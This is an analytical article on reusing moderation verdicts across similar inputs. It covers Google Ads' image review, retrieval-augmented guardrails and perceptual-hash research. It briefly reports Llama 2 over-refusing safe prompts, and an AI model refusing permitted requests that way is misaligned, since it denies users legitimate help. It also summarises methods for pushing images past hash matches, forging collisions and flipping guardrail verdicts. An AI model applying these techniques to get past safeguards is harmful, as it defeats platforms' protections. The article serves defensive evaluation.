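For image ads, Google has a large model check a small selection and copies its verdicts to images that look almost the same, whereas Uber runs its guardrail on every request. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in two pages. Google wants to find violations before an ad enters the auction that decides which ads people see. The paper reports results for one policy, "Non-Family Safe", which restricts nudity, sexually suggestive images and sexual merchandise.

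### How the system works

Suppose an underwear shop uploads the same photo 50 times, each time with a different price in the corner. Running a large model on all 50 would mostly repeat the same work. Google's system avoids this in five steps:

1. The software selects images that may break the policy. It looks for images that resemble known violations, images from accounts with past violations and, in some cases, images that a smaller model scores as risky.
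2. It removes images that the large model reviewed on earlier days, as well as repeats within the current batch. It also drops inactive images and images that already have a label, then picks a varied sample of the rest.
3. The large model answers a question about each remaining image, such as whether it contains sexually suggestive content. The software turns the answer into a yes or a no.
4. The system stores selected images with their labels. If another image is similar enough to a stored one to count as a near-duplicate, it gets the same label.
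5. All labelled images, including those with copied labels, help to find candidates for the next round.

The software measures similarity by the distance between two images' embeddings. A mistaken match during the search for candidates only leads to an unnecessary check, because the large model still judges the image. But if the software copies a label because of a mistaken match, the image gets a wrong verdict, which the large model is unlikely to correct because the second step drops images that already have a label.

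Removing duplicates can also reuse a verdict, though less visibly. If the large model allowed the shop's photo on Monday, the system may drop a new version on Tuesday as already reviewed. The new version then skips the large model's review, just as it would if the system had copied the "allow" verdict to it, although Google's other checks may still catch it. Qiao and colleagues don't say how closely two images must match for the system to drop one as a duplicate.

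### What the numbers measure

Google ran the system on 400 million ad images from a 30-day period. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 400,000, reached the large model. Copying its labels to similar images doubled the number of ads marked as violations. The system labelled roughly twice as many images as a smaller model that did not use an LLM, and with higher precision (a larger share of the flagged images broke the policy). Among image ads, it helped remove more than 15% of the impressions (the times an ad appears on a screen) that violated this policy.

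Most of the thousandfold reduction in checks comes from choosing which images to review, and much less comes from copying "block" verdicts. Even if all 400,000 reviewed images had been violations, doubling that number would have added only 400,000 copied verdicts, counting each image once. If the large model had checked those images too, it would have reviewed at most 800,000 images, which is still only 0.2% of the total.

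There is also less reason to avoid checks now than in 2024. ResponseGuard, the single-pass guard that takes about 156 milliseconds for an input with an image, could check 400 million images in 30 days on about 24 graphics cards. This estimate doesn't cover how accurately it would apply Google's policy.

### What the paper leaves out

Qiao and colleagues give no similarity threshold, no precision figure and no error rate for copied labels. A copied label can be wrong because the model misjudged the stored image, or because the new image needs a different verdict. Suppose the model misjudges a share e of the stored images, and a share q of matches join two images that need opposite verdicts. If these errors are independent, the share of copied verdicts that are wrong is

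e × (1 − q) + (1 − e) × q

The first term covers wrong verdicts copied to images that should get the same verdict, and the second covers correct verdicts copied to images that should get the opposite one. The paper reports neither e nor q, but if e were 5% and q were 4%, for example, about 8.6% of copied verdicts would be wrong.

One wrong verdict can also affect many people. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged to violate its rules, and its software automatically removes posts that match them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case in which Meta had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. Of the 215 users who appealed the resulting removals, 98% won. But Meta restored the disputed post, and others showing the cartoon, only after the Board took up the case.

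The Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish its banks' error rates and limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank after someone flags it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

Google's paper also reports no test of deliberate evasion. This matters because *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) reports that bad advertisers create many similar ads, hoping some will get through. An advertiser can escape the copied "block" by altering an image until it no longer matches. The system might still select the image for review because of the account's history, but Google's paper doesn't report how often this works.

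### What Google has published since

Wallace and colleagues studied the same policy and describe it as prone to false positives. They had a model judge the advertiser as a whole, using its ads, its website domains and the audience it targets. On a small set of advertisers reviewed by hand, the method was 95% accurate at identifying those that follow the policy. They chose this approach partly because an innocent-looking phrase can be a problem in the context of a particular brand. A verdict stored for an image alone leaves out that context, much as the language school's cache key can leave out whether a test is under way.

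*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024) describes a system that compares images with written descriptions of forbidden content, so Google can cover a new policy without first collecting many labelled images. According to the paper, methods that rely on human labelling often struggle to keep up with the volume of ads and changing policies.

In 2026, Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reported that the company had blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and caught more than 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them. That percentage can only include violations that Google eventually found. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, a type of text ad, as soon as advertisers submitted them. The post does not mention copied verdicts.

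### When similar inputs need opposite verdicts

Copying a verdict across the underwear shop's 50 photos is reasonable, since a new price rarely changes whether an image is suitable for families. But researchers have built several collections of pairs in which a small change reverses the correct verdict.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing them. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. If a cache treated these two prompts as the same, one of them would get the wrong verdict.

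Models that read the whole prompt can make a similar mistake. Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 38% of the safe prompts outright, which the researchers attribute to oversensitivity to certain words. But GPT-4 refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts while refusing all but one of the unsafe ones. A capable model can therefore distinguish the safe prompt from the unsafe one in most of these pairs, whereas a cache that matches the two prompts gives both the same verdict.

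A small edit can also change the correct verdict on an image. For *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing model to change only the feature that made each unsafe image break the policy, such as an insulting gesture. They discarded failed edits and kept 1,510 pairs. Each pair has one safe and one unsafe image, so giving both the same verdict is right exactly half the time. The eight models they tested were given the policy and scored between 57.9% and 73.0%. A full check was therefore more accurate than copying a verdict, but still often wrong. The most common error was to call both images safe.

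The embeddings explain some of these errors. Helbling and colleagues measured similarity with the image encoder of LLaVA 1.5, one of the tested models. The encoder placed the two images in a pair closer together than the most similar safe and unsafe images in the original collection. The closer together the two images were, the more likely LLaVA was to misjudge the pair. So if a cache and its guardrail use the same encoder, they may fail on the same images.

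Some verdicts depend on the picture and text together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) gives the example of a caption about loving the way someone smells today, which is an insult over a picture of a skunk but harmless over one of roses. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) uses a photo of a protective railing at the edge of a drop. Changing "behind" to "beyond" turns a safe question about where to stand into an unsafe one.

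Training can make an embedding follow the policy more closely. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) shows three hateful memes, each with two harmless versions. An existing detector gave the harmless versions similarities of 0.70 to 0.91 to the hateful ones, where 1 is the maximum. With the new training method, the similarities fell to between −0.57 and −0.998. These are selected examples, but they show that the problem is not inherent in all embeddings. However, an embedding trained for one policy may need retraining when the policy changes.

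None of these collections shows how often near-duplicates in ordinary traffic have opposite verdicts, because the researchers built the pairs to be difficult. But an advertiser would also try small changes to get a forbidden image past a stored "allow".

### Past cases as evidence

An operator can also use similar past cases without copying their verdicts. The software looks up those cases and adds them to the guardrail's prompt, and the guardrail then judges the new input. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives reference material along with a request.

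*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version built at Meta. For each prompt, the software finds the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones in a library of about 7,000. A fine-tuned language model receives all four, with explanations of their labels, and then classifies the prompt. The model can therefore compare the prompt with both safe and unsafe examples, whereas a cache returns the verdict stored with its match.

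The library is also easy to update. Chen and colleagues tested the system on a collection of prompts unlike its training data, where it scored only 0.229 out of a maximum of 1 on a measure of how well it separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. Adding 1,691 examples from this collection and another raised the score to 0.791 without retraining the model. Such an update takes minutes to hours, while retraining usually takes days to weeks. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, use the same approach at Google and report that they can begin enforcing rules against a new kind of violation within days.

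#### How wrong or irrelevant cases affect the verdict

Chen and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect Class-RAG by reversing every label in its library and removing the explanations. The model changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones, a difference the researchers attribute to the base model's safety training. Wrong "block" labels were therefore almost as damaging as they would be in a cache, while wrong "allow" labels usually didn't change the verdict. The test was extreme, since all four examples were wrong every time.

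Past decisions can also influence a model on requests that have nothing to do with harmful content. Yao (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a policy, a request and three past cases. The model approved one borderline request in none of six runs when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. Across a larger set of requests, reversing the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by 43 percentage points. The effect fell to 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, so the model gave less weight to less relevant decisions.

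Poor matches can still affect the model's verdict. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested a moderation system that retrieves short rules drawn from past cases. In one message, a person said they had put their head down on a desk and cried from exhaustion, and that nobody noticed. Without retrieved rules, the model correctly treated this as ordinary sadness. With retrieval, the system supplied rules about mental-health risks because the message mentioned similar feelings, and the model classified it as a higher-risk case. In another example, the model mistook a harmless question about family background and dating for discrimination. It made these errors even though it had instructions to use the retrieved rules only when they were relevant.

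*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found that adding harmless Wikipedia articles to the guardrails' input reversed about 11% of their verdicts on harmful queries and 8% of their verdicts on answers, even though the articles contained no verdicts. Most of the reversals that the researchers could assess were from right to wrong. Class-RAG may be less vulnerable to this, because its training data included retrieved examples.

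#### What the extra evidence costs

Sun and Zhang ran their tests on 1,500 inputs from a real moderation service, 934 of them risky and 566 harmless. They compared a model without past cases, one with a fixed summary of common rules, and one with ten rules retrieved for each input.

| Measure | No past cases | Fixed summary | Ten retrieved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detailed category | 46.7% | 69.4% | 82.1% |
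| Risky inputs missed | 4.3% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 6.4% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Average time per check | 0.29 s | 0.30 s | 0.58 s |

The large improvement in the first row comes from sorting inputs into detailed categories, of which the third level alone has 94. The improvement is smaller for a simple "allow" or "block" verdict. Retrieval reduced missed risky inputs from about 40 to 11 but raised false alarms from about 36 to 40. An operator mainly worried about blocking harmless messages might prefer the fixed summary, which is also faster because a prefix cache can reuse the model's work on it.

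Direct reuse avoids the check. Retrieval doubled the time per check and does not reduce the number of checks, but it can make a guardrail more accurate or update it quickly.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that trades a language model's judgement for speed and consistency. Each past case has its own similarity threshold, and every case that matches a new input casts one vote according to its label. No language model makes the final decision, so small changes in a policy's wording can't accidentally alter verdicts, as they can when a model applies the policy. Moderators can also change how a case votes in future by changing its label. Several matching cases can outvote one wrong label, but they can't correct an embedding that places harmless and harmful inputs close together.

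## Perceptual hashes: how often altered images escape a match

Google has not reported how often altered images escape a stored "block" verdict, but other researchers have measured how often they escape a match when perceptual hashes are used. A perceptual hash is a short code for an image, designed to change little when the image is altered slightly. Most of this research concerns blocklists of illegal images, where a missed match matters more than in a cache, because an image that misses the cache still gets a full check.

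### How PDQ compares two images

Meta released PDQ in 2019 as open-source software for finding copies of known images. As Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye explain in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), it turns an image into 256 bits in four steps:

1. The software converts the image to grayscale and reduces it to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad shifts between light and dark, and others are fine detail. Each pattern gets a number for its strength.
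3. It keeps 256 numbers for broad patterns and discards the rest.
4. It finds the median of the 256 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Suppose the third step kept only four numbers: 5, −2, 9 and 1. Their median is 3, so the code is 1010. If an edit raises the last number from 1 to 6, the median becomes 5.5 and the code becomes 0011. Changing one number has changed two bits.

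To compare two images, the software counts the bits in which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The images X and Y match if

d(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ T

where h computes the code, d counts the differing bits and T is the threshold. This threshold limits difference, not similarity, so a higher number makes matching looser. When the underwear shop changes the price in the corner of its photo, the broad patterns barely change and few bits flip. Unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, or 128.

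Jain and colleagues searched about 1.19 million images from ImageNet, a public collection of photos, for pairs with similar PDQ codes and checked matches by eye. Their results show where PDQ stops being reliable.

| Bits that differ | Matches that were real copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | All of a sample of 100 |
| 2 to 54 | 1,339 of 1,404 (95%) |
| 56 to 66 | 151 of 842 (18%) |
| 68 | 7% of a sample |
| 70 | 4% of a sample |

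In this collection, matches were reliable up to about 54 bits, but most were wrong slightly above that. The share of correct matches would be higher in traffic with more copies.

Most of the studies also cover PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) describes both. They are designed mainly to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft released PhotoDNA, which produces a 1,152-bit code, in 2009. More than 70 companies use it, including Cloudflare and Dropbox. Apple released NeuralHash in 2021. It uses a neural network and produces a 96-bit code.

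### Ordinary edits

People often crop, compress and resize images without trying to evade detection. Madden and colleagues applied four common edits to 1,000 images and measured how many bits changed in three hashes, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Compression and resizing always changed less than 30% of the bits. But when a match required a change of less than 10%, resizing alone broke the match for 99% of images with PhotoDNA, 27% with PDQ and 22% with NeuralHash. The other two edits, which altered the picture more visibly, changed at least 30% of the bits in 44% to 100% of cases.

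In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found far fewer failures. They tested eight neural-network hashes, and ordinary edits broke an average of at most 0.8% of matches for each one. Both studies included NeuralHash, so the type of hash cannot explain the whole difference. Differences in edit strength and thresholds probably explain much of it.

A strict limit on false matches makes images with ordinary edits harder to recognise. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) set each method's threshold so that it wrongly matched about one pair of images in 10 million. The best method then missed 24.5% of altered copies. They also found that adding an invisible watermark stopped 62% of images from matching their earlier codes under ISCC, an international standard for identifying media files.

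### Deliberate evasion: Jain and colleagues

Jain and colleagues studied client-side scanning, a proposal in which a messaging app compares each image with a list of illegal images before encrypting it. The attacker has an image from the list and wants a copy that looks the same but no longer matches.

The attacker is assumed to have black-box access. They don't know how the hashing algorithm works, but they can get the hash of any image, as often as needed, because the app computes it on their own phone. They also know the match threshold.

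The tests covered PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. In the version that Jain and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2022, the images came from a set of 1,187,974 ImageNet photos. In each of ten runs, the researchers drew a database of 100,000 images and attacked 1,000 of them, for a total of 10,000 attempts per hash. They tried four thresholds for each hash, which for PDQ were 30, 70, 85 and 90 bits.

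More than 99.9% of the attempts succeeded. The only failure was a single image in one run against aHash, one of the simpler hashes.

The images that escaped a match usually changed only slightly. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, Jain and colleagues call an average change of up to 0.10 per pixel imperceptible. At the loosest threshold, 73% of the images that escaped PDQ stayed within that limit, compared with 84% to 100% for the other hashes. Escaping PDQ therefore required the most visible changes, but the attack still worked.

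Madden and colleagues put the attack's maximum at about 8 million queries per image. Jain and colleagues report that the attack finished well before the limit on most images, which still implies hundreds of thousands of queries.

An operator might try adding the altered copies to the blocklist. To test this, the researchers altered each of 100 images 50 times. The distance between copies of the same image was about equal to the threshold, so blocking one copy would often fail to block another.

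A service could instead act only after a user has sent several matching images. Jain and colleagues compared users whose 1,000 images included 100 altered illegal ones with users who sent none. Both groups were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because an altered illegal image matched about as rarely as an innocent one.

### Why a looser threshold is not a solution

With a looser threshold, an attacker must change the image more to escape a match, but more innocent images also match. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect for WhatsApp, whose users sent about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. They assumed that one image in 10,000 is illegal and that the database holds 100,000 images.

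The illegal images then number 450,000 a day, which leaves about 4,499,550,000 innocent ones. If the system wrongly flags a share f of the innocent images, the daily number of false alarms is

4,499,550,000 × f

At a threshold of 90 bits, PDQ wrongly flagged about 36% of innocent images in the tests, which works out to 1.6 billion false alarms a day. The table shows the estimates for three thresholds. The last column assumes the system catches every illegal image, so it is the best possible case.

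| PDQ threshold | Innocent images flagged | False alarms a day | Flagged images that are illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 bits | 0.02% | 1 million | 31% |
| 85 bits | 2.9% | 130 million | 0.3% |
| 90 bits | 36% | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |

At 70 bits, the system correctly clears 99.98% of innocent images, yet more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. This happens because innocent images outnumber illegal ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than there are illegal images. If only one image in 10 million were illegal, the system would still raise about a million false alarms a day but flag only 450 illegal images.

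The size of the database matters as much as the threshold, because every stored image is another chance of a false match. If one comparison goes wrong with probability p and the database has N images, the share of innocent images that match something is roughly

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An error rate of about one in 230,000 comparisons is enough to flag 36% of innocent images when 100,000 images are stored. With a million stored images, the same rate would flag almost 99%. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a service with millions of entries needs an error rate of one in 10 million or lower. Even at one in 10 million, about 10% of unrelated images would match something in a database of a million. A cache that reuses verdicts by similarity also becomes more likely to produce false matches as it fills up.

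The 2022 version of the paper overestimated false alarms at strict thresholds. It reported about 5 million a day for PDQ at 30 bits, but it had counted correct matches between duplicate images in ImageNet as errors. After removing 8,526 duplicates, Jain and colleagues found that the error rate at the strictest thresholds was close to zero. They then dropped those thresholds from the paper, arguing that such strict settings are not reasonable for detecting illegal content.

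An operator may well accept more missed copies in return for almost no false alarms. vPDQ, a tool that applies PDQ to video, counts two frames as matching if they differ in at most 31 bits. The figure of more than a billion false alarms shows that an operator cannot stop this attack by loosening the threshold, since the attack still succeeded at 90 bits, but it doesn't describe how PDQ performs at a strict setting.

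At that setting, with 500,000 images in the database, only 23% of the altered images escaped PDQ entirely, because the rest happened to match some other entry. But a setting this loose also flags a large share of other images.

### Why Madden and colleagues found the hashes robust

Madden and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting "notable robustness" when they attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash with black-box access. Their attacker could also see the hash of each submitted image, but was limited to 5,000 queries per image and an average change of 0.10 per pixel. The test used 100 ImageNet images.

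An attack counted as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the code's bits. The researchers chose this threshold because the codes of most pairs of different images differ by at least that much. They also reported results for other thresholds. The table gives the success rate of the best attack on each hash.

| Bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
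| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In this test, 92% of images escaped PhotoDNA, so it was not robust even by the researchers' own standard. PhotoDNA had the longest code of the hashes tested and was the easiest to evade. Longer codes therefore don't guarantee safety, although *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a review of ways to verify images and other media, lists them as a possible defence.

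The result for PDQ depends heavily on the cut-off. A 30% cut-off is 77 of the hash's 256 bits, but a system with a threshold of 31 bits loses the match once 32 bits (12.5%) change. The success rate against that system is between 10% and 64%, and probably closer to 64%.

When the attacker must change more of the hash to escape a match, the main difference between Madden and colleagues' study and Jain and colleagues' is the number of queries allowed. Madden and colleagues report that the earlier attack, with up to 8 million queries, changed at least 30% of PDQ's bits in 73% of images. Their own attack, with up to 5,000 queries, did so in 1% of images under the same limit on visible change. The studies also used different attack methods, so the query limit may not explain the whole gap.

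Escape rates also depend on how much visible change a test allows. In one of Madden and colleagues' examples, changing 30% of the hash bits required an average change of 0.05 per pixel for PhotoDNA but 0.14 for PDQ. The altered image escaped PDQ but counted as a failure because it was too noisy. They also cite a 2023 attack by Prokos and colleagues that succeeded against PhotoDNA on 90% of images with 30,000 queries, but changed the images by 0.2 per pixel. Someone sharing illegal material may accept an image that grainy, though an advertiser needs an attractive one.

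#### Which limits are realistic

A limit of 5,000 queries makes sense if each query means uploading an image to someone else's service. An advertiser who uploaded thousands of versions of a forbidden picture would attract attention, and Google's system already looks more closely at accounts with past violations. The advertiser would also see only whether the ad was accepted, which reveals much less than the hash would.

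The query limit makes less sense for PDQ, because its code is public and an attacker can run it on a private computer, making as many queries as time allows. Madden and colleagues also acknowledge that slow software restricted how many queries they could run, so the limit partly reflects their own setup.

Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA confidential, but software that appears to reproduce it leaked in 2021. Apple's NeuralHash can be extracted from its devices, although Apple has updated it since the first version became public. An operator who relies on keeping a hash algorithm secret therefore has to consider how long it will stay secret.

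Even while a perceptual hash remains secret, the secrecy gives incomplete protection. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, cites work in which Hao and colleagues evaded matching on a remote server with a limited number of queries. It adds that a change that confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others, so an attacker may be able to alter an image until it evades a public hash and then use it against a secret one.

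### Newer attacks

In *Atkscopes* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues attacked PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and pHash, an older hash on which PDQ is based. They altered 50 ImageNet images for each hash, and every attack succeeded. The attacker always knew the threshold and had black-box access to every hash except NeuralHash, where the attacker could also see the neural network's internal workings (white-box access).

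Zhang and colleagues set loose thresholds, each equal to the smallest distance between any two of 157 different images. For PDQ, the threshold was 92 bits, or 36% of the code, so the attack had to change even more of the code than Madden and colleagues required.

The attack on PDQ took an average of 70 to 79 rounds of computation, and the attack on PhotoDNA took 132 to 138. One round can involve several queries, so the query counts may be higher. The researchers ran both attacks on ordinary desktop processors, so an attacker would not need expensive equipment.

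The images changed more visibly than one might expect from this success rate. Zhang and colleagues say they prioritized success and speed over image quality. They measured visible change with LPIPS, a score that compares images using features from a neural network, where 0 means no difference. The average was about 0.2 for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, and 0.45 to 0.49 for PDQ. In Sun and colleagues' work, images with scores of 0.23 to 0.27 already had visible differences in texture. In that work too, PDQ required the largest changes.

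Sun and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker had access to the hash model. Averaged over three limits on visible change, white-box attacks on the eight hashes they tested succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for black-box attacks. For NeuralHash, the rates were 100% and 35.2%. Black-box rates ranged from 0% to 73.1%, so an operator cannot assume that hiding the model will protect every hash equally well.

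Training a hash on altered images has not closed this gap. Sun and colleagues evaded DINOHash, a hash trained in this way, in 100% of white-box tests and 15.6% of black-box tests. The white-box result contradicts *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which states that such adversarial training makes evasion extremely difficult even for an attacker who has the model.

| Study | Attacker's access | Success rate | Visible change | Cost per image |
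|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Black-box | Over 99.9% on five hashes | Usually slight, larger for PDQ | Up to 8 million queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Black-box | PhotoDNA 92%, NeuralHash 28%, PDQ 1% | At most 0.10 per pixel | Up to 5,000 queries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box, but white-box for NeuralHash | 100% on four hashes | Often visible, largest for PDQ | 19 to 138 rounds on average |
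| Sun and colleagues | White-box and black-box | 98.6% and 20.6% on average | Three limits, with clear damage at the highest | No figure in the main results |

#### A defence that works best before publication

Sun and colleagues also tested a defence called DualShield, which leaves the hash itself unchanged. When a new image arrives, the software adds random noise to it and to the stored image, compares them, and repeats this many times. The majority result decides whether they match. An image's owner also alters it slightly before publishing it, so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold.

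| Defence | White-box attacks that succeed | Black-box attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Repeated noisy comparisons | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Repeated comparisons and altered originals | 11.8% | 1.3% |

The full defence suits a photographer who wants to find copies of her own pictures. But a guardrail operator usually receives images that other people have already made, so it can use only the repeated comparisons, which barely help against black-box attacks.

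The defence also makes some hashes worse at matching images after ordinary edits. For SSCD, the share of ordinary edits that broke a match rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The repeated comparisons take extra computing time, which reduces what a cache can save.

DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee that small enough changes cannot break a match. An earlier method, CertPHash, trains a new hash to provide this kind of guarantee. But the guarantees apply only to changes much smaller than the ones that many hashes withstood in the tests, and they do not cover cropping or rotation.

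A hash can also resist evasion by matching too many images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, C-PDQ, one of the CertPHash models, withstood every black-box attack even without DualShield, but it also matched every pair of unrelated images.

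## Perceptual hashes: how often different images match

When an altered image escapes a match, a cache loses only the time for one full check. A match between two different images does more harm, because one of them gets the other's verdict. Researchers have studied three kinds of match:

- An accidental match occurs when an unaltered image happens to match an unrelated one.
- A colliding pair is any two different images that match. An attacker who searches for one doesn't care which two images they are.
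- A forced match occurs when an attacker alters an image until it matches a chosen target.

### The birthday estimate

An ideal hash would choose each bit of an image's code as if by tossing a coin. Apple's NeuralHash produces 96-bit codes, so if it were ideal, two unrelated images would have a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of sharing a code. To match one particular image, an attacker would have to hash about 2⁹⁶ others, which is far beyond any computer.

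Finding any colliding pair is much easier, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. The group forms 253 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a match. N images form about N²/2 pairs, so with n-bit codes the expected number of matching pairs is about

N² / 2ⁿ⁺¹

The first match tends to appear when N is close to the square root of 2ⁿ. For 96 bits, this is 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion images.

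Getting a cache to allow a forbidden image is a task of intermediate difficulty, because the image can match any stored "allow" entry. With a million such entries, an attacker would still need about 2⁷⁶ attempts against an ideal 96-bit hash.

These estimates assume that only identical codes match. Accepting codes that differ in some bits makes different images more likely to match, even with an ideal hash. The table shows this effect for an ideal 256-bit hash, the same length as PDQ.

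| Bits allowed to differ | Chance that two unrelated images match | Images hashed before the first match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | About 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 31 | 1 in 10³⁷ | About 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 90 | 1 in 850,000 | About 1,200 |

Jain and colleagues' results imply that PDQ produces about one wrong match in 230,000 comparisons at a threshold of 90 bits. That is only about four times the ideal rate, so the loose threshold is the main cause of wrong matches at that setting.

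### Accidental matches

Real hashes do worse than the ideal when unrelated images share the features that the hash keeps. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large public image collection, used pHash to find duplicates. The hash gave some unrelated images codes that differed by a single bit. These images included horizontal stripes, small objects on a plain background, and products centered on a white background. An ad cache could make the same error with product photos and give an underwear shop's photo the verdict stored for a picture of a shoe.

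Different photos of faces can also match. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) hashed 202,599 celebrity photos and looked for matches between different images, without altering the images or needing to know how the hashes work. The first NeuralHash match appeared after about 2¹⁶ images, compared with the 2⁴⁸ expected of an ideal hash.

The researchers also tested PhotoDNA, which encodes each image as 144 numbers. Two images match if the distance between their codes is below a threshold. Microsoft keeps its threshold secret, so the researchers used two values from earlier work.

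| Hash | Matching pairs of different images | Images hashed before the first match | Similar images that failed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes only | 12 | About 70,000 | 65% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | About 131,000 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | About 25,000 | 18% |

The same test on images without people produced no wrong matches with either hash. The difference comes from the way NeuralHash encodes faces. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 in about half of all images. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of images. That imbalance alone would lower the estimate from 2⁴⁸ to about 2⁴³·⁵ images. Many bits also tend to change together, so they carry less information than independent bits would.

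Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express the combined effect as the length of an ideal hash with the same rate of accidental matches. For faces, NeuralHash's 96 bits are equivalent to about 31. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits are equivalent to about 34 at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one. A long hash therefore gives little protection against accidental matches if its bits are predictable or the threshold is loose.

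Even rates this low produce many mistaken matches when a system stores many images. NeuralHash matched about one pair of different faces in 1.7 billion. The researchers estimate that in a collection of 100 million faces, 5.5% would match a different face. For PhotoDNA, the estimates are 0.5% at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one. A cache that held verdicts on 100 million face photos would make mistaken matches at similar rates, although many of those matches would return the right verdict by chance.

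When the researchers blurred the photos heavily, 588 of them shared a NeuralHash code with a different image, up from 24 without blurring. A hash that an operator has tested only on sharp photos may not work as well on low-quality ones.

The celebrity photos are mostly front-facing portraits, so they resemble each other more than ordinary pictures do. The estimate for PhotoDNA's stricter threshold rests on a single match. NeuralHash would probably miss fewer matches in use than it did in the test, because Apple's documents indicate that its system would also accept nearly identical codes, but accepting them would increase the number of wrong matches.

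Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. It had put a new version on Macs around the end of 2023, but this version also produced 12 wrong matches among the unblurred faces and more than 1,000 among the heavily blurred ones.

### Forced matches

In August 2021, Apple proposed to compare photos that users uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. Each device would compute the NeuralHash codes, so the neural network had to be on the device, and researchers could extract it. Anonymous researchers quickly published unrelated images that had been deliberately made to match.

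Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They had white-box access to NeuralHash and used the codes of 20,580 dog photos in place of Apple's secret database. They altered 10,000 other images, and 90.8% ended up with exactly the same code as one of the dog photos. A successful attack took 1,190 steps of computation on average.

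Most of the altered images contained patches of color, often hardly noticeable. The average similarity to the original was 0.96, where 1 means identical. The test was easier than matching one chosen picture, since each image was altered to match the dog photo with the closest code. But an attacker who wants any stored "allow" from a cache can also choose the closest target.

Hiding the neural network would not have solved the problem. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) produced nearly matching codes without access to the network's parameters. They exploited NeuralHash's nearly linear behavior and proposed a fix that uses standard cryptography.

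#### PDQ and PhotoDNA

In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) made different images match under PDQ and PhotoDNA with black-box access. Their attacker could compute the code of any image and knew the target's code, but did not need the target image. The researchers chose 30 random pairs of ImageNet photos and tried to make the first photo in each pair match the second.

The attack reached the match threshold for all 30 pairs with PDQ and for 17 with PhotoDNA. It took about three hours for PDQ and four for PhotoDNA, and the researchers expected better software to shorten this. In a separate comparison of several versions of the attack, the success rate for PhotoDNA was higher, at 83% to 90%.

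Prokos and colleagues used loose thresholds, set just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 different images. For PDQ, the threshold was 90 bits, so the result is weak evidence about a system that allows only 31 bits to differ.

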